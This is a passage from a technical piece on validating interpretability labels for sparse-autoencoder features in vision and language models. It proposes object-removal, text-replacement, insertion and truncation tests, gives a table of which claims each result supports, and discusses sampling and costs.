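In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image instead of the original photograph, strengthen one feature in its vision encoder, and prompt the language model to describe the image. Larger language models produced better explanations, and a hybrid method that also used the images that most activated the feature did best.

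The empty image helps here because it contains no grass that could end up in the label. If the answer for a supposed grass feature is "a rabbit", the label needs rechecking. But a feature that is active on rabbits and one that is active around them might both lead to that answer. Steering shows what a feature's direction conveys to the rest of the system, but not what in a real photograph made the feature active, so it can't replace removing the object.

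### Versions for text

Text is easier to edit than photographs, because replacing a word leaves no hole. Suppose a feature is active on "chair" in "She ordered coffee. The chair by the window was free." The text version of the object-removal test replaces "coffee" with an unrelated word such as "soup" and measures the feature's activation at "chair" again. If the activation falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the index is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. A replacement with the same number of tokens is better than a deletion, which shifts every later token and may leave the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing "window" is the equal-sized control, and replacing "chair" itself tests whether the current word matters.

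Moving the mention of coffee provides two more tests. The first is to put the coffee sentence after the one containing "chair". A left-to-right model can't use it at "chair", so the activity there must be the same as in a text without the coffee sentence, apart from rounding error. Any other result means there is a mistake in the code, such as reading the wrong token. The second is to keep the mention before "chair" but add neutral sentences between them, which shows how quickly the signal fades.

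Inserting the mention into neutral text tests whether it is enough to activate the feature. One would put "She ordered coffee" before passages about tax law or football and measure the feature in the passage, using an unrelated sentence of the same length as a control. Ma and colleagues used an insertion test on supposed reasoning features. The words they inserted are wrong for testing a displaced feature, but one can still judge the result as they did, by dividing the average change by the standard deviation and counting 0.8 or more as a large effect.

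Truncation is useful when the cause is unknown. A researcher cuts the first half of the text, keeps the marker token at the beginning, and runs the model again. If the feature stays active at the same word, the remaining half is enough to activate it. If not, the researcher restores half of what was cut. With a single cause in 64 sentences, six steps will find it. If the text mentions coffee several times, the search will find only the last mention that is enough by itself. Every cut also changes the positions of the remaining tokens, so the researcher should confirm the result by replacing the suspected sentence in the full text.

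Of these checks, only the insertion test has been published for SAE features. The others are proposals, although Sofroniew and colleagues have used the replacement design for emotion readings.

### What each result allows a researcher to claim

Table rows that begin with "also" add to the rows above them. Each claim applies to the kinds of input the researcher tested and may not hold for others.

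| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The activation map is bright on the grass | The feature is active on the grass |
| The cause map is bright on the rabbit | The feature may depend on the rabbit |
| The index is high for painting out the rabbit and near 0 for painting out lawn | The feature's activity on the grass depends on the rabbit or something removed with it |
| Also, replacing the rabbit with other animals silences the feature | The dependence is specific to rabbits |
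| Also, the feature stays active on sand, snow and a kitchen floor | The feature signals a rabbit elsewhere, whatever the patch shows |
| Also, a second rabbit on the tested patch silences the feature and a cat does not | The feature signals a rabbit elsewhere but not at this patch |
| The index is near 0 for painting out the rabbit and high for replacing the grass | The feature depends on the grass |
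| Both indices are high | The feature depends on both |
| Steering the feature draws a rabbit | The feature's direction conveys "rabbit" to the decoder |
| Setting the feature to zero lowers the "rabbit" score | The classifier uses the feature |

Most published labels for SAE features rest on the evidence in the first row, which is acceptable for a provisional label that helps someone browse a dictionary. Claiming that a classifier relies on backgrounds requires stronger evidence, namely the result in the last row and the result in either the seventh or the eighth.

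### Sampling a large dictionary

Most of the work of checking 32,000 features doesn't grow with the number of features, because a single run of the model on an edited photograph gives the value of every feature at every token. Suppose a team chooses 50 classes and 20 photographs of each. The originals, the four edits in the controls table and the version with a second rabbit (or other object) on the tested patch come to 6,000 images. That means 6,000 runs, fewer than the 8,000 that Fel and colleagues used for one cause map. Most of the effort would go into making 5,000 good edits.

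This screen would cover 32,000 × 50 = 1.6 million feature-class pairs, so the team should confirm its candidates on photographs it didn't use to pick them, as in the proposed coffee experiment.

Cause maps and steering need separate work for each feature, so they have to be run on a sample. The sample should include all the confirmed candidates, the features that matter most for the classes in question, and a random selection of the remaining features, because the screen may miss some mislocated ones. If 200 features pass the screen and closer checks confirm 120 of them, at least 120 features are mislocated. If 3 of 300 randomly chosen other features are also mislocated, the same rate would give about 318 among the 31,800 that the screen rejected. The best estimate of the total is then 438 features, or 1.4%, most of which the screen missed.

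A random sample is also better than the first hundred features, which Han and colleagues used. With 400 random features, an observed share of 14% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, half the margin for 100 random features. If a random sample of 300 contained no inverted features, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, or 320 features in a dictionary of this size.

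For part of their work, Kim and colleagues sampled one token per image, with probability proportional to its contribution to the model's output, to avoid filling the sample with uninformative sky and grass. This is a good way to find features that affect decisions, but it can't show how common mislocated features are in the whole dictionary.

### Costs and false alarms

| Check | Status | Main cost | Typical errors |
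|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values and average positions | Published | Runs on unedited images | A class may always appear in the same setting |
| Shifted crops | Published | Ten runs per feature | Misses steady "Elsewhere" maps |
| Comparing shares of activity and cause | Measures published, comparison proposed | Outlines, and one forward and one backward pass per map with AttnLRP | Flags position-only features; depends on the attribution method |
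| Removing the object, with controls | Proposed for SAE features | Several edits per photograph | Fills add content or leave traces |
| Steering and reconstruction | Published | A trained image decoder | Shows effects and not causes; the feature may not change as intended |
| Editing text | Insertion published, the rest proposed | Writing matched texts | Edits also change grammar, position or tone |

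For text, the checks take modest compute. Ma and colleagues needed about one hour on a single graphics processor to select and test features for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and about two more to search for counterexamples with a language model. Looking for encoded absences with non-target attribution is relatively compute-intensive. It roughly doubled the compute needed for training in Hesse and colleagues' debiasing experiment, so it makes sense to reserve it for features with a negative index.

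Features that appear only on registers or the class token should be listed separately. They have no activation map over the image, so a program that compares maps may report a share of zero and flag them all as mislocated. For these features, the check should be what in the image activates them, which can be found with a cause map or an edit, without comparing locations.

Nobody knows how often these checks would be wrong in practice, but a team could measure this with features whose cause it already knows. Given a probe $r(p)$ that is 1 on rabbit patches and 0 elsewhere, one can build an artificial "Elsewhere" feature from a model's real tokens:

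$$z(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_q r(q) - 2r(p) - 0.3\big)$$

A team can test a check on an artificial feature that is 0.7 around a rabbit, 0 on the rabbit and 0 in pictures without one. They can also test it on the opposite case, a probe for grass, which should respond to grass whether or not there is a rabbit. If the check labels the artificial feature "grass", or reports that the grass probe depends on rabbits, they will know about the error before relying on the check for features the team doesn't understand.
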